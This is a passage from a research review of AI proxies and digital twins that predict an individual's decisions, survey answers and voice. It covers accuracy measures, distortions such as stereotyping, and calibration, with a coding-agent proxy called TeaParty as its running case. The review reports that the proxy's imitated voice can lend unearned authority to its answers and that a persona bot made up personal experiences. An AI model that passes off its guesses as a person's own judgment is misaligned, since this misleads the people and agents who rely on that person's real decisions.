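Representativity(π\*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π\*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

Here τ is the mechanism that turns people's contributions into a result, ω is the result, and Q measures the value of ω to each participant. L measures the gap between the average value when the real people take part and the average value when their representatives do. The formula gives the largest such gap over all the mechanisms and valuations considered. Despite the name, a lower number is better, and zero means that the representatives are equivalent to the people.

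A clone is only one kind of representative in this sense. Jarrett and colleagues prove this by constructing a model that keeps the person's probabilities for the relevant content but always uses the same irrelevant detail. If that detail never affects the payoffs, replacing the person with this model doesn't affect them either.

Matching probabilities suits a simulation better than it suits a proxy that must give one answer. If the lead would refuse 70% of the time, a model that independently refuses 70% of the time agrees with the lead in only 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), while a proxy that always refuses agrees in 70%.

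### Replacing people in a search for consensus

The experiment used data from 1,662 online sessions with 2,290 participants in the UK. In each session, three to five people wrote opinions on a divisive question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement for the group, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The participants did not see each other's texts.

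Jarrett and colleagues replaced only the critiques. They fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on critiques people had written, and tested them on 330 sessions whose participants and questions were not in the training data. The models' context contained the participant's opinion on the current question, the group's draft, and what the participant had written about other questions.

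One participant accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The fine-tuned 30B model's response also agreed with the draft and warned against making people leave. The fine-tuned 1B model produced a generic comment that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well". Without fine-tuning, the 30B model's response questioned whether the tax should exist at all.

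Across the test sessions, fine-tuning the models and using larger ones both brought their critiques closer to those the participants wrote. A separate model then estimated how strongly each participant would agree with the group's final statement. Critiques from models without fine-tuning significantly reduced the estimated agreement, but those from fine-tuned models reduced it little or not at all, even when these models replaced everyone in the group. A person's earlier opinions and critiques were much more useful to the models than demographic facts.

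The lead's proxy has a harder job, because these models already had the participant's opinion on the question and only had to predict how that person would respond to a draft. A poor representative can also score well on this measure if the mediator would have ignored the person's objections anyway. When a model replaced just one participant, the choice of model made little difference to the final statement, apparently because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques.

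Jarrett and colleagues did not ask participants whether they endorsed the critiques written for them, but recommend that future work do so. They intend the method for simulations that help design better decision procedures, and say they are "not advocating for their deployment as substitutes for human accountability in decision-making". Their models learn to imitate people, including people's biases, and are not trained to be factually accurate or transparent.

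### Voice as a separate skill

Most of the lead's style is irrelevant, in Jarrett's sense, to a coding agent, but a human colleague can use it as evidence of who is speaking. A proxy can imitate that style well and predict the lead's decisions badly, or the reverse.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, 2026) compared several methods on more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Fine-tuning was better at reproducing the volunteer's style in everyday chat, while retrieval and memory systems were better on opinions and preferences. No method passed when acquaintances had to pick the volunteer's real reply from a set of candidates, but the methods did much better when strangers were judging.

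*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) also found that improving a model's memory of a person does not necessarily improve its imitation of their style. People chatted for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then rated how human the other party seemed from 1 to 7. Adding a memory system to a fine-tuned model raised its rating from 3.50 to 4.17 on topics that needed personal knowledge, such as a favourite holiday, but on general topics, such as pineapple on pizza, the rating fell from 3.48 to 3.19. These differences are uncertain because each version had only about a hundred conversations. The version with memory passed as the person in 44% of chats, compared with 25% for the best model without fine-tuning and 71% for the real people.

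*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested imitation more systematically, dividing it into six skills. Three concern content (keeping to the person's opinions, recalling facts about them and reasoning as they would) and three concern expression (vocabulary, tone and sentence structure). The material came from Chinese microblogs, Telegram messages and characters in eight novels.

The model first read some of a person's earlier writing and a new message. In one test, it picked the person's real reply from four options. In another, it wrote a reply, and GPT-5 judged which of the four options the reply most resembled. GPT-5 also scored the written reply from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real one. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4, which did best at picking the real reply. Guessing would give 25% in the first two columns.

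| Material | Picked the real reply | Wrote a reply closest to the real one | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microblogs | 53.9% | 37.5% | 2.67 |
| Telegram messages | 84.4% | 52.9% | 1.67 |
| Novels | 90.2% | 53.4% | 2.02 |

The models were worse at writing as someone than at recognising that person's writing. On the scoring scale, a 2 means a major failure in opinion, reasoning or style, and a 3 means the opinion is right but detail is missing. The average reply was therefore far from a convincing substitute, though these models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better.

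The model under test may have got its high scores for picking a reply by recognising machine-written text rather than the person. A language model wrote the wrong options for the novels and, by one of the paper's two descriptions, for the Telegram messages too. On the microblogs, where other users wrote the wrong options, Claude Sonnet 4 was right only about half the time.

Du and colleagues report that models were strongest on vocabulary and opinions and weakest on tone and recall. The paper is inconsistent, since its abstract lists sentence structure as a weakness and its conclusion lists opinions, but it lists recall as a weakness each time. A proxy with this profile would use the lead's favourite words but fail to recall that the lead approved the encryption library.

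The paper also rates models considerably below humans, but the evidence is thin. On a sample of 50 microblog questions, the majority vote of three annotators was right on 33 and GPT-5 was right on 30.

### Whether a familiar voice adds authority

A convincing imitation of the principal's voice could make an answer more persuasive even when the record doesn't support it. The recipient may take the style as a sign that the answer came from the principal, and so give it the weight of the principal's judgment.

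There is some evidence for the first step. In the human-only rounds of their imitation game, Wellyanto and colleagues asked players how they had tried to tell a friend from an impostor. The players mostly mentioned word choice, typing habits and signs of personality, and rarely values or preferences. This is partly because they discussed invented emergencies, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask unrelated personal questions. They identified the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds, and those who guessed wrong still reported an average confidence of 72%.

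*The Wade Test*, by Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, reports an experiment on the second step, putting the answer in the person's voice. At the software company Zapier, employees' questions were answered by both the chief executive, Wade Foster, and a chatbot trained on his messages and public statements. Employees identified the bot's answers correctly 59% of the time. They rated answers as less helpful when they believed the bot had written them, even if Foster had. To check whether people were simply attributing bad answers to machines, the researchers ran a second study in which they labelled other executives' answers as human or AI, regardless of the true source. The AI label still lowered the ratings.

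Foster's reaction, in Harvard Business Review's *Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before Using AI to Write Messages* (2025), is the closest thing to a direct example of the risk. Foster never read one of the bot's answers and thought "That's not me!", but sometimes thought "I kind of disagree". The bot had drawn on Foster's writing but missed its context, and Foster suspected that others might not have noticed.

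A model can also sound authentic without knowing a person's private views. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) found that people rated a model's imitations 0.66 standard deviations more authentic than politicians' real debate answers. The gap fell to 0.22 when raters saw the two side by side. The real answers were transcripts of live speech, so the model's smoother prose probably helped.

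*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) suggests that a familiar voice alone may have a limited effect. Participants heard short clips of artificial characters with cloned voices of people they knew, and often said they had too little information to judge the character's personality. Judging personality is quite different from deciding whether to follow an instruction, so the result may not apply to that decision.

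None of these experiments varied the voice and the quality of the answer independently. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in a neutral style and in the principal's style, and measure how often they acted on it. I expect style to matter less for the lead's coding agents, because the software already delivers the proxy's text to them as the human's answer, so they would probably act on it even if the imitation were poor.

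Labelling every reply as AI-written would reduce any false authority, but *The Wade Test* suggests it would also make people value good answers less. It would be more useful to mark which parts quote the lead and which the proxy inferred.

### Asking instead of advising

Alternatively, the proxy can make a weaker claim when its grounds are weak. In *Speak With AI Andrew!*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes this approach in a talking companion based on his own personality. His team looks for cases where AI Andrew says something Ng would not, and adjusts the system to correct them. The system combines retrieval, short- and long-term memory, and several models, along with automated processes that propose improvements.

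The team found that many language models gave advice too readily, without enough context. Ng prefers to give advice only when he is fairly confident, and otherwise to ask a question. AI Andrew should ask what the user thinks of applying a technology, or which technology would suit the problem best, instead of recommending one. The user usually knows more about their own situation, so a question can lead to a better decision. Ng gives no measurements of how well this works, and says that AI Andrew still sometimes gives questionable advice. AI Andrew also told a tester about climbing mountains that Ng has never climbed.

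A proxy can still recommend something by asking a question. If it asks "What do you think about using this library?" in the lead's voice, the agents may take that as a hint to use it. Asking "How much code would you have to maintain without one?" leaves the choice open, and the agents can find out the answer.

Asking is also Ng's personal habit, and a proxy for someone who gives blunt orders would be less faithful if it copied that habit. TeaParty also instructs its proxy to ask one specific question before approving when agents first present their intentions, but it does so because earlier versions approved too readily.

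Asking the recipient helps only if the recipient has the missing information. The agents can report how much code a time zone conversion needs and who maintains the library, but the proxy has to ask the lead whether "never write our own" was meant to cover time zones.

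## How accurately proxies reproduce individual people

The lead's proxy has to infer an answer about time zones from decisions about other things, so the lead would want to know how often such inferences are right. Most of the evidence comes from surveys. Researchers ask people hundreds of questions, have a model predict some of the answers from the rest, and compare the predictions with the real answers. The headline results range from a correlation of 0.20 to an accuracy of 92%, largely because the studies use different measures and different kinds of question.

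### Measures and baselines

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of questions on which the model chooses the same option as the person. It suits yes-or-no decisions such as whether to add a library, but on a seven-point scale it counts a near miss as completely wrong. Many studies therefore give partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| ÷ range of the scale

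If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model answers 6, the model is off by one point out of a possible six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This partial credit makes scores look high. A model with no information about the person can answer 4 to every question and score at least 0.5 on each, because it is never more than three points off.

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. Suppose the agents make 100 requests about dependencies in a year, and the lead would refuse 80. A proxy with an empty record that is told to refuse everything would match the lead 80 times. If the real proxy matches 85 times, its record has added only five correct answers.

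People also don't always give the same answer twice. Test-retest agreement is the share of answers that people repeat when researchers ask them again, usually a couple of weeks later. A proxy's normalised accuracy is its accuracy divided by this share. If the proxy matches 85 of the 100 decisions and the lead would repeat 90, its normalised accuracy is 85/90, or 94%. Refusing everything would score 80/90, or 89%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between this baseline (80) and the lead's own consistency (90) the proxy closes. Here it closes five of the ten points, or half.

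Test-retest agreement is a benchmark that a proxy can exceed, not a strict upper limit as Brunet assumes. If a lead refuses at random 70% of the time, a proxy that always refuses will match the lead's answers more often than the lead repeats them, so its normalised accuracy will be above 100%.

Correlation is more confusing because researchers can calculate it across people or across questions. Suppose two leads rate, from 1 to 10, how willing they are to add a library for each of three purposes, and a model predicts their ratings without any information about either lead.

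| Purpose of the library | Lead A | Lead B | Model's prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Dates | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Formatting text | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Within each person, the correlation between the real and predicted ratings is above 0.95, because nearly all programmers would rank the three purposes in this order. But the model doesn't predict differences between people. It gives both leads the same rating for dates, so its ratings don't show which of them is more willing to add a date library. A high correlation across people requires some knowledge of the individuals, because general knowledge alone can only produce a high correlation within each person.

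### What two hours of interview add

Park and colleagues collected enough data to calculate all of these measures for the same people. After the interview, their 1,052 participants took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey about politics, religion, family and work. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, which left 150. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each participant's answers to these. When its context included the participant's survey answers, that context excluded the answer to the question being predicted.

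The last two columns of this table follow from the first.

| Basis for the prediction | Exact agreement | Divided by retest | Distance covered from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% | – |
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Participant's short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
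| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Given both the interview and the survey answers, the model matched 72.8% of the participants' answers, which is 92% of the rate at which participants matched their own. Predicting the most common answer for everyone already reaches 75% of that rate. The model closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. Both the 92% and two-thirds figures are correct, but the second is more useful to a builder who wants to know how much the interview and survey answers contribute.

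The most commonly cited figure from this research is a normalised accuracy of 85%. It comes from the first version of the study, in 2024, which used the older model GPT-4o with interviews alone. The equivalent figure in the current version is 87%. Five of the authors have founded or hold equity in companies that simulate people, although the study's design and data collection predate those companies.

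The fine-tuned model's 75.2% is harder for a proxy to reach than the table suggests, because the researchers trained that model, the smaller open Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions it later had to predict. Without that training, it scored 69.0%. Gradient-boosted trees, an ordinary statistical method, reached 72.6% when trained the same way, without reading any interviews. Claude Opus 5.5 matched that method without any training on the questions. A proxy would also have to predict answers without such training, because nobody has hundreds of other leads' answers to the agents' question about time zones.

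The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model had to rely on looser associations or give a generic answer. The interviews helped most with facts about people's lives. On background and work, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the participants' own answers when asked again. On confidence in institutions, the figures were 61% and 74%. Survey answers predicted attitudes better than interviews did, which is probably why the two worked best together.

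A much shorter interview would have been nearly as useful. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Random removal leaves something from most parts of the interview, so a 24-minute interview on a single subject might not do as well. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries gave 68.7%, so the participants' wording contributed little beyond the facts.

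Summaries of survey answers have had more mixed results. In tests on a different set of people, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.7% accuracy with full survey answers and 68.0% with summaries. A condensed record can therefore work, but a builder should check that it keeps the details needed to answer the questions.

### Choices with money at stake

The interviews and surveys did not help with the economic games. In one game, four participants each received $4 and decided how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the four. In another, participants could send some of $3 to a stranger. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the stranger decided how much to return. The other games involved splitting $5 with someone, returning money to a sender, and choosing whether to cooperate when betrayal paid more.

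Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's predictions were off by 0.29 on average when it was given interviews and surveys, and by 0.27 when it was given only demographics. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants made the choices a second time, their answers differed from their first ones by 0.21.

Choices in these games are hard to predict. When 200 participants chose again, they made the same choice only 53% of the time. Even so, the correlation between their first and second choices, across people within each game, was 0.44. The correlation between participants' choices and the predictions of the model given interviews was only 0.11, so the model could barely predict which people would be more generous than others.

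The model seems to have stayed close to its own default. With no information about the person, it put half its money into the common pot and sent half to the stranger. With interviews and surveys, it put in 56% and sent 52%, while real participants put in 74% and sent 68%. The record made much difference only in the game about cooperation. The model cooperated 98% of the time with only demographics and 70% with the full record, much closer to the participants' 64%.

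Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show what people believe about themselves and what they value, but not how they act when being generous means giving something up. They propose adding observed behaviour to the record. A log of an engineering lead's past decisions already records behaviour, so it might avoid this problem, but the games in their study don't test that.

### Five hundred answers and nineteen new studies

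Toubia and colleagues got much worse results from a similarly large record. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, asking each person 500 questions about personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, and demographics, which took about two and a half hours in total. The test tasks were mostly classic psychology experiments, plus a survey about buying products. With partial credit, digital twins scored 71.7%, random guesses 59.2%, and the participants' own repeated answers 81.7%. The twins' normalised accuracy was therefore 88% of the participants' own score, but they closed only 56% of the gap between random guessing and that score. The comparison did not include demographics.

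Some averages mask large errors on individual questions. One question described a flu that kills 10% of those it affects and a vaccine that prevents it but has a 5% chance of killing the patient. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their AI twins. When asked to estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct figure, 54, which many people don't know.

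Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave the twins a harder test. They preregistered 19 new studies, publishing their plans in advance, and invited the same people back to take part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. GPT-4.1 answered as each person, with all of that person's earlier answers in its context.

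| Information given to the model | Accuracy with partial credit | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Only the question | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full record improved accuracy over demographics by 0.002, which is not statistically significant. It did improve the correlation, but only to 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

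A model's predictions can correlate better with people's answers without becoming more accurate, because the model may learn how people differ and still get their answers wrong. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Given only their demographics, the model predicts 3 for both, so each prediction is off by one point. Given their full records, it predicts 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but leaves each prediction off by one point. The correct order might satisfy a researcher, but it isn't enough for a proxy, which has to answer as each person would.

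Peng and colleagues identified five ways in which the twins distorted people:

- The twins differed too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the model's generic answers than to those of the people they represented.
- They relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closer still to what the model predicted from demographics alone.
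- They represented some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Their opinions leaned in particular directions. For example, they trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- They were too knowledgeable and too rational. They often gave textbook answers where people made mistakes.

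The last distortion involved people's tendency to stick with the default option. The twins showed this tendency in a well-known experiment but not in a new one that tested the same thing. They had probably learned the published result in training, which is a reason to distrust accuracy figures from classic experiments.

### Why the results differ so much

The studies by Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues differ in how they calculate correlation, which model they use, what the record of each person contains and how closely the test questions resemble it, so their apparently contradictory results may be compatible.

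Some of the gap depends on whether the correlation is calculated within each person or across people. Park and colleagues' simulations based on interviews correlated with participants' personality scores at 0.83 within each person but 0.56 across people. Yet on the social survey, their simulations based on both interviews and survey answers also did well across people, with correlations of 0.64 for questions with ordered options and 0.76 for yes-or-no questions. These two figures are estimates for the attitudes underlying the answers and tend to be higher than ordinary correlations, but probably not by enough to explain the gap from 0.20.

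The choice of model seems to matter less. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested several newer models on the *Twin-2K-500* tasks and got accuracies of 67.8% to 72.0%, no real improvement on the original 71.7%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. These models are all weaker than Claude Opus 5.5, but a stronger model alone would probably not close the gap between proxies and the people they represent, because in the study by Park and colleagues the much smaller Qwen model came within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same material.

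The most important difference is probably how closely the test questions resemble the record. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Synthetic Personalities*, which uses the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984 and was not designed for building twins. For each of 500 people, three small open models received up to 766 answers about work, income, housing, health and family, and predicted the answers to 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation across people was 0.59, although these models were weaker than most of those Peng and colleagues tried.

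| | Park and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Kinzinger and Hartmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Interview and survey answers | 500 answers, largely on psychology | Up to 766 answers on life circumstances and views |
| Test questions | From the same survey | From 19 new studies | From the same survey |
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-4.1 | Three small open models |
| Gain over demographics | 12.4 points | 0.2 points | 5.2 points on average |
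| Correlation across people | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.20 | Up to 0.59 |

The gains are not strictly comparable, because Park and colleagues count only exact matches and the other studies give partial credit, but the pattern is clear. The German study split its questions at random between the record and the test, so most test questions were closely related to questions in the record. Someone's answers about their job and household help a lot in predicting their other answers on the same subjects, but would help much less in predicting whether they would share a particular news article.

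Other results fit this explanation. Zhang and Ma found that models predicted personality questionnaires almost as well from the most relevant answers as from everything available. Park and colleagues' simulations had a correlation across people of only about 0.11 in the economic games, which had little in common with the interviews. That is lower than the average in the 19 new studies, so a good model with a rich record can do just as badly when the question has little in common with anything in the record.

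In the German study, three quarters of a person's answers gave most of the benefit of the full record, and choosing the questions on which people differed most was no better than choosing at random. With the full record, all three models were more accurate when given the original questions and answers than when given a written summary. Reasoning before answering made the models better at telling people apart, but Kinzinger and Hartmann saw no general improvement in accuracy.

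Park and colleagues repeated the five tests for distortion on their own simulations. The test for generic answers gave the clearest result. They ran the model with no information about a participant, then checked whether each simulation's answers matched those of that generic version or the real person more often.

| Information given to the model | Agreement with generic answer | Agreement with the person |
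|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 75% | 61% |
| Interview and survey answers | 64% | 73% |

Simulations given only demographics reproduced the problem that Peng and colleagues had described. With interviews and surveys, the simulations were closer to the person than to the generic answer, and slightly closer to the person than to the demographic stereotype, by 3.6 percentage points. Gaps in accuracy by education and income shrank to no more than the gaps in people's own consistency, and the simulations had almost no overall liberal or conservative lean. There was still no overall improvement on the games.

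Peng and colleagues got their best accuracy for political moderates, who were among the worst-predicted people in the earlier simulations built from interviews. The scoring may explain the difference. Partial credit, unlike exact agreement, favours people whose answers are near the middle of a scale, because no prediction can be very far from them.

These tests show that a rich record can overcome most of the distortions on questions related to that record, but not that it would do so on the 19 new studies. To test that, researchers would have to ask those studies' questions of people who had also given long interviews.

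When the simulations with full records differed from the generic answer, they matched the participant 67% of the time, while the generic answer would have been right at most 25% of the time. So if the engineering lead's proxy gives a different answer with the record than without it, the new answer is probably better, but on these figures it would still be wrong about one time in three.

### Answering as the type and not the person

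*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) measured how strongly a model falls back on a typical persona when it has little information about someone. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each description included the person's country and personal values. The researchers then compared the models' answers to 15 questions about attitudes with the person's own.

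The models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the person described, but at 0.59 and 0.55 with the average answer of real people with the same profile. Those people's own answers correlated with that average at only 0.44, so the models' answers were, in effect, more typical of each profile than the answers of people who had it.

If the profiles account for 19% of the variation in real answers, as Suchecki and Florès estimate, even the best possible prediction from them would have a correlation of only √0.19, or about 0.44, with individuals' answers. The models reached a little under two thirds of that correlation. Most of what made each person's answers distinctive was missing from the profiles, so a better model could not have predicted it from them.

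The models answered as if the profile determined a person's answers far more than it does. On the same scale, it accounted for 62% of the variation in Gemini's answers and 47% in GPT-5-mini's. When the researchers withheld the characteristic that had most influenced an answer, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions, so losing an important fact didn't make the answers much less definite. A proxy with no record of why the lead refused a library might rely on another detail, such as the lead's job title, and answer just as firmly.

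Asking a proxy the same question again doesn't show whether it answers as the person would, because a model's answers can vary less than a person's. When Suchecki and Florès reran the models on the same profiles, the answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people with the same profile. In the study by Park and colleagues, simulations with full records repeated 95% of their survey answers on a second run, while the participants repeated 80%. The lead's proxy could therefore refuse the time zone library ten times in a row even if the lead would sometimes accept it.

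Rich records reduce this tendency but don't remove it. These are some of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured across their whole sample.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
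| Size of effects in five experiments, relative to participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The narrow spread makes people with unusual views seem more ordinary than they are. The high correlations mean that the model infers too much about one opinion from another, when real people often hold odd combinations of views. For example, a team lead who dislikes dependencies may be enthusiastic about other kinds of outside help, but a proxy with this bias would tend to assume that the lead dislikes anything the team hasn't written itself.

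Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's social-media posts and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more posts didn't reliably reduce the error. The models did best with people who scored near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, the models' answers often stayed near the centre, or were accurate at one extreme and inaccurate at the other.

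These were older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may infer more from the same posts. But GPT-4 could answer fairly consistently in character when the researchers gave it a person's personality scores, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. Its main difficulty was inferring the person's character from their writing. A proxy built from a lead's chat messages may have the same difficulty, and a short interview about how the lead makes decisions could be more useful than years of casual messages.

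### From survey answers to decisions at work

An engineering lead's proxy has some advantages over these research twins, because its record consists of decisions and many new questions will be close to old ones. A question from the agents about a second encryption library resembles the German study, where the record already covered the subject, while a question about whether to open an office in Japan is more like the 19 new studies. The time-zone question falls in between, because the record includes related decisions but they conflict.

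A proxy's task also differs from a survey in ways that make it harder, so accuracy on a survey probably overstates how well the proxy will do. Survey questions come with a list of options, while a proxy often has to write its own answer, with conditions and reasons. In Li and colleagues' test on public figures, even the best method's written replies fell well short of matching the real ones. Survey respondents also get every question, easy or hard, while a capable coding agent asks the proxy only about what it can't settle itself, so the proxy gets harder questions overall.

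Accuracy also depends on how much time has passed since the record was made. The simulations by Park and colleagues matched 72.8% of the answers that participants gave in the first round, when they also gave the survey answers in the record. The same simulations matched 70.7% of the answers given two weeks later. The drop is small, but a proxy always has to predict answers that come after its record, and the lead's oldest decision is 200 days old.

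Most survey answers have no consequences for the person giving them. The games did involve money, and the record helped least there, but the sums were small and the games unfamiliar, so I would not conclude that a proxy can't predict how a lead will spend a budget. Still, good accuracy on opinions is weak evidence that it can, and a builder should test it on actual spending decisions before relying on it.

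The lead also can't tell from an average which answers are wrong, although the probabilities that Claude Opus 5.5 stated for its survey answers were well calibrated. An average doesn't show whether a proxy is better than the alternative, either. If a lead has an experienced deputy, the proxy should be compared with the deputy's guess, just as a proxy for a patient who can't speak should be compared with a relative's guess.

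None of this replaces testing a proxy on the decisions it will actually make, and nobody has yet run such a test for TeaParty. By default, TeaParty saves pairs of predicted and real answers only for questions the proxy was unsure about, so a score based on them would leave out every answer the proxy gave by itself. A fair score would require the lead to answer a random sample of all the agents' questions without seeing the proxy's replies. The same questions should go to a copy of the proxy with no record and to one with another lead's record, and the lead should answer some of them again a few weeks later.

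Even then, if the proxy matched the lead on 80 of 100 questions, the 95% margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. TeaParty's developers expect 50 to 200 interactions, so a proxy may have made most of the decisions it will ever make by the time the lead knows its accuracy with any precision.

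## How sure the proxy is and when it should ask the person

A probability attached to each answer could help identify the wrong answers, which an average can't do. The software could pass on the answers that are very probably right and send the other questions to the lead. For this to work, the probabilities have to match how often the answers are right, and they have to differ from one question to the next.

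### Calibration and resolution

If a well-calibrated proxy gives many requests a 0.8 chance of refusal, the lead refuses about 80% of them. Resolution is how far the probabilities separate the requests the lead would refuse from those the lead would approve.

Suppose three proxies predict the lead's response to the same 100 requests for new libraries, of which the lead would refuse 80.

- Proxy A gives every request a 0.8 chance of refusal.
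- Proxy B gives 80 of the requests a 0.95 chance, and the lead refuses 76 of them. It gives the other 20 a 0.2 chance, and the lead refuses 4 of them.
- Proxy C sorts the requests exactly as B does, but it is always certain, so it states 1 where B states 0.95 and 0 where B states 0.2.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability that the lead will refuse request i, and yᵢ is 1 if the lead refuses and 0 if not. A lower score is better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its actual estimate.

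When a proxy uses only a few different probabilities, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

= Σ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Each group k contains the nₖ requests with the same stated probability pₖ, and the lead refuses a share oₖ of them. The overall share of refusals is ō, here 0.8. Uncertainty depends only on ō, so it is the same for every proxy. For Proxy B, resolution is 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8)², or 0.09.

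| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Proxy B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Proxy C | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Proxy A is perfectly calibrated and has no resolution. Its forecasts would be just as well calibrated for any lead who refuses four in five requests, regardless of which requests they refuse. Proxy C is overconfident but still scores much better than A.

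C's fault is also easier to repair. Once the lead has decided enough requests, the software can calculate that a stated 1 means 0.95 in practice and a stated 0 means 0.2, and substitute the correct figures, which turns C into B. Substitution can't improve A, because A doesn't show which requests are different, so A needs more information about the lead.

### Good calibration from very little information

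Park and colleagues ran this kind of test on 200 of their participants. They had Claude Opus 5.5 state a probability for every option of each survey question, then compared its Brier score with that of a forecaster that always predicts the sample's own distribution of answers. The resulting skill score is 0 for a model that does no better than this forecaster and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Basis for the forecast | Miscalibration | Resolution | Skill score |
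|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of answers in the sample | – | about 0.057 | 0 |
| Demographics | 0.0001 | 0.062 | 0.03 |
| Interview | 0.0004 | 0.089 | 0.21 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.0014 | 0.102 | 0.28 |

Even the sample's distribution has some resolution, because nearly everyone agrees on some questions and opinion divides on others. Demographics added almost nothing to that resolution, yet the simulations given only demographics were the best calibrated. Their stated probabilities were typically off by about one percentage point (after taking square roots), compared with about four for the simulations with the fullest records.

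A proxy can be almost perfectly calibrated with next to no information about its principal, as long as it reports how often people in general give each answer. Di Cursi and colleagues similarly warn that a low average error isn't by itself evidence of individual prediction. A builder who wants to show that a proxy's confidence is useful should report resolution or a skill score alongside calibration.

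The result is still encouraging, since the richer simulations gained a good deal of resolution and lost very little calibration. But the survey questions had fixed options and covered subjects close to those in the record. A model may not be as well calibrated when it writes a free reply about a software library, and the best evidence on this comes from studies of models answering factual questions.

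### Four ways to get a confidence figure

The easiest way to measure how sure a proxy is is to ask the model for a number, but that number is usually too high. The models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They lowered their confidence too little on harder questions, so their overconfidence grew with difficulty. This is a particular problem for a proxy that gets mostly hard questions.

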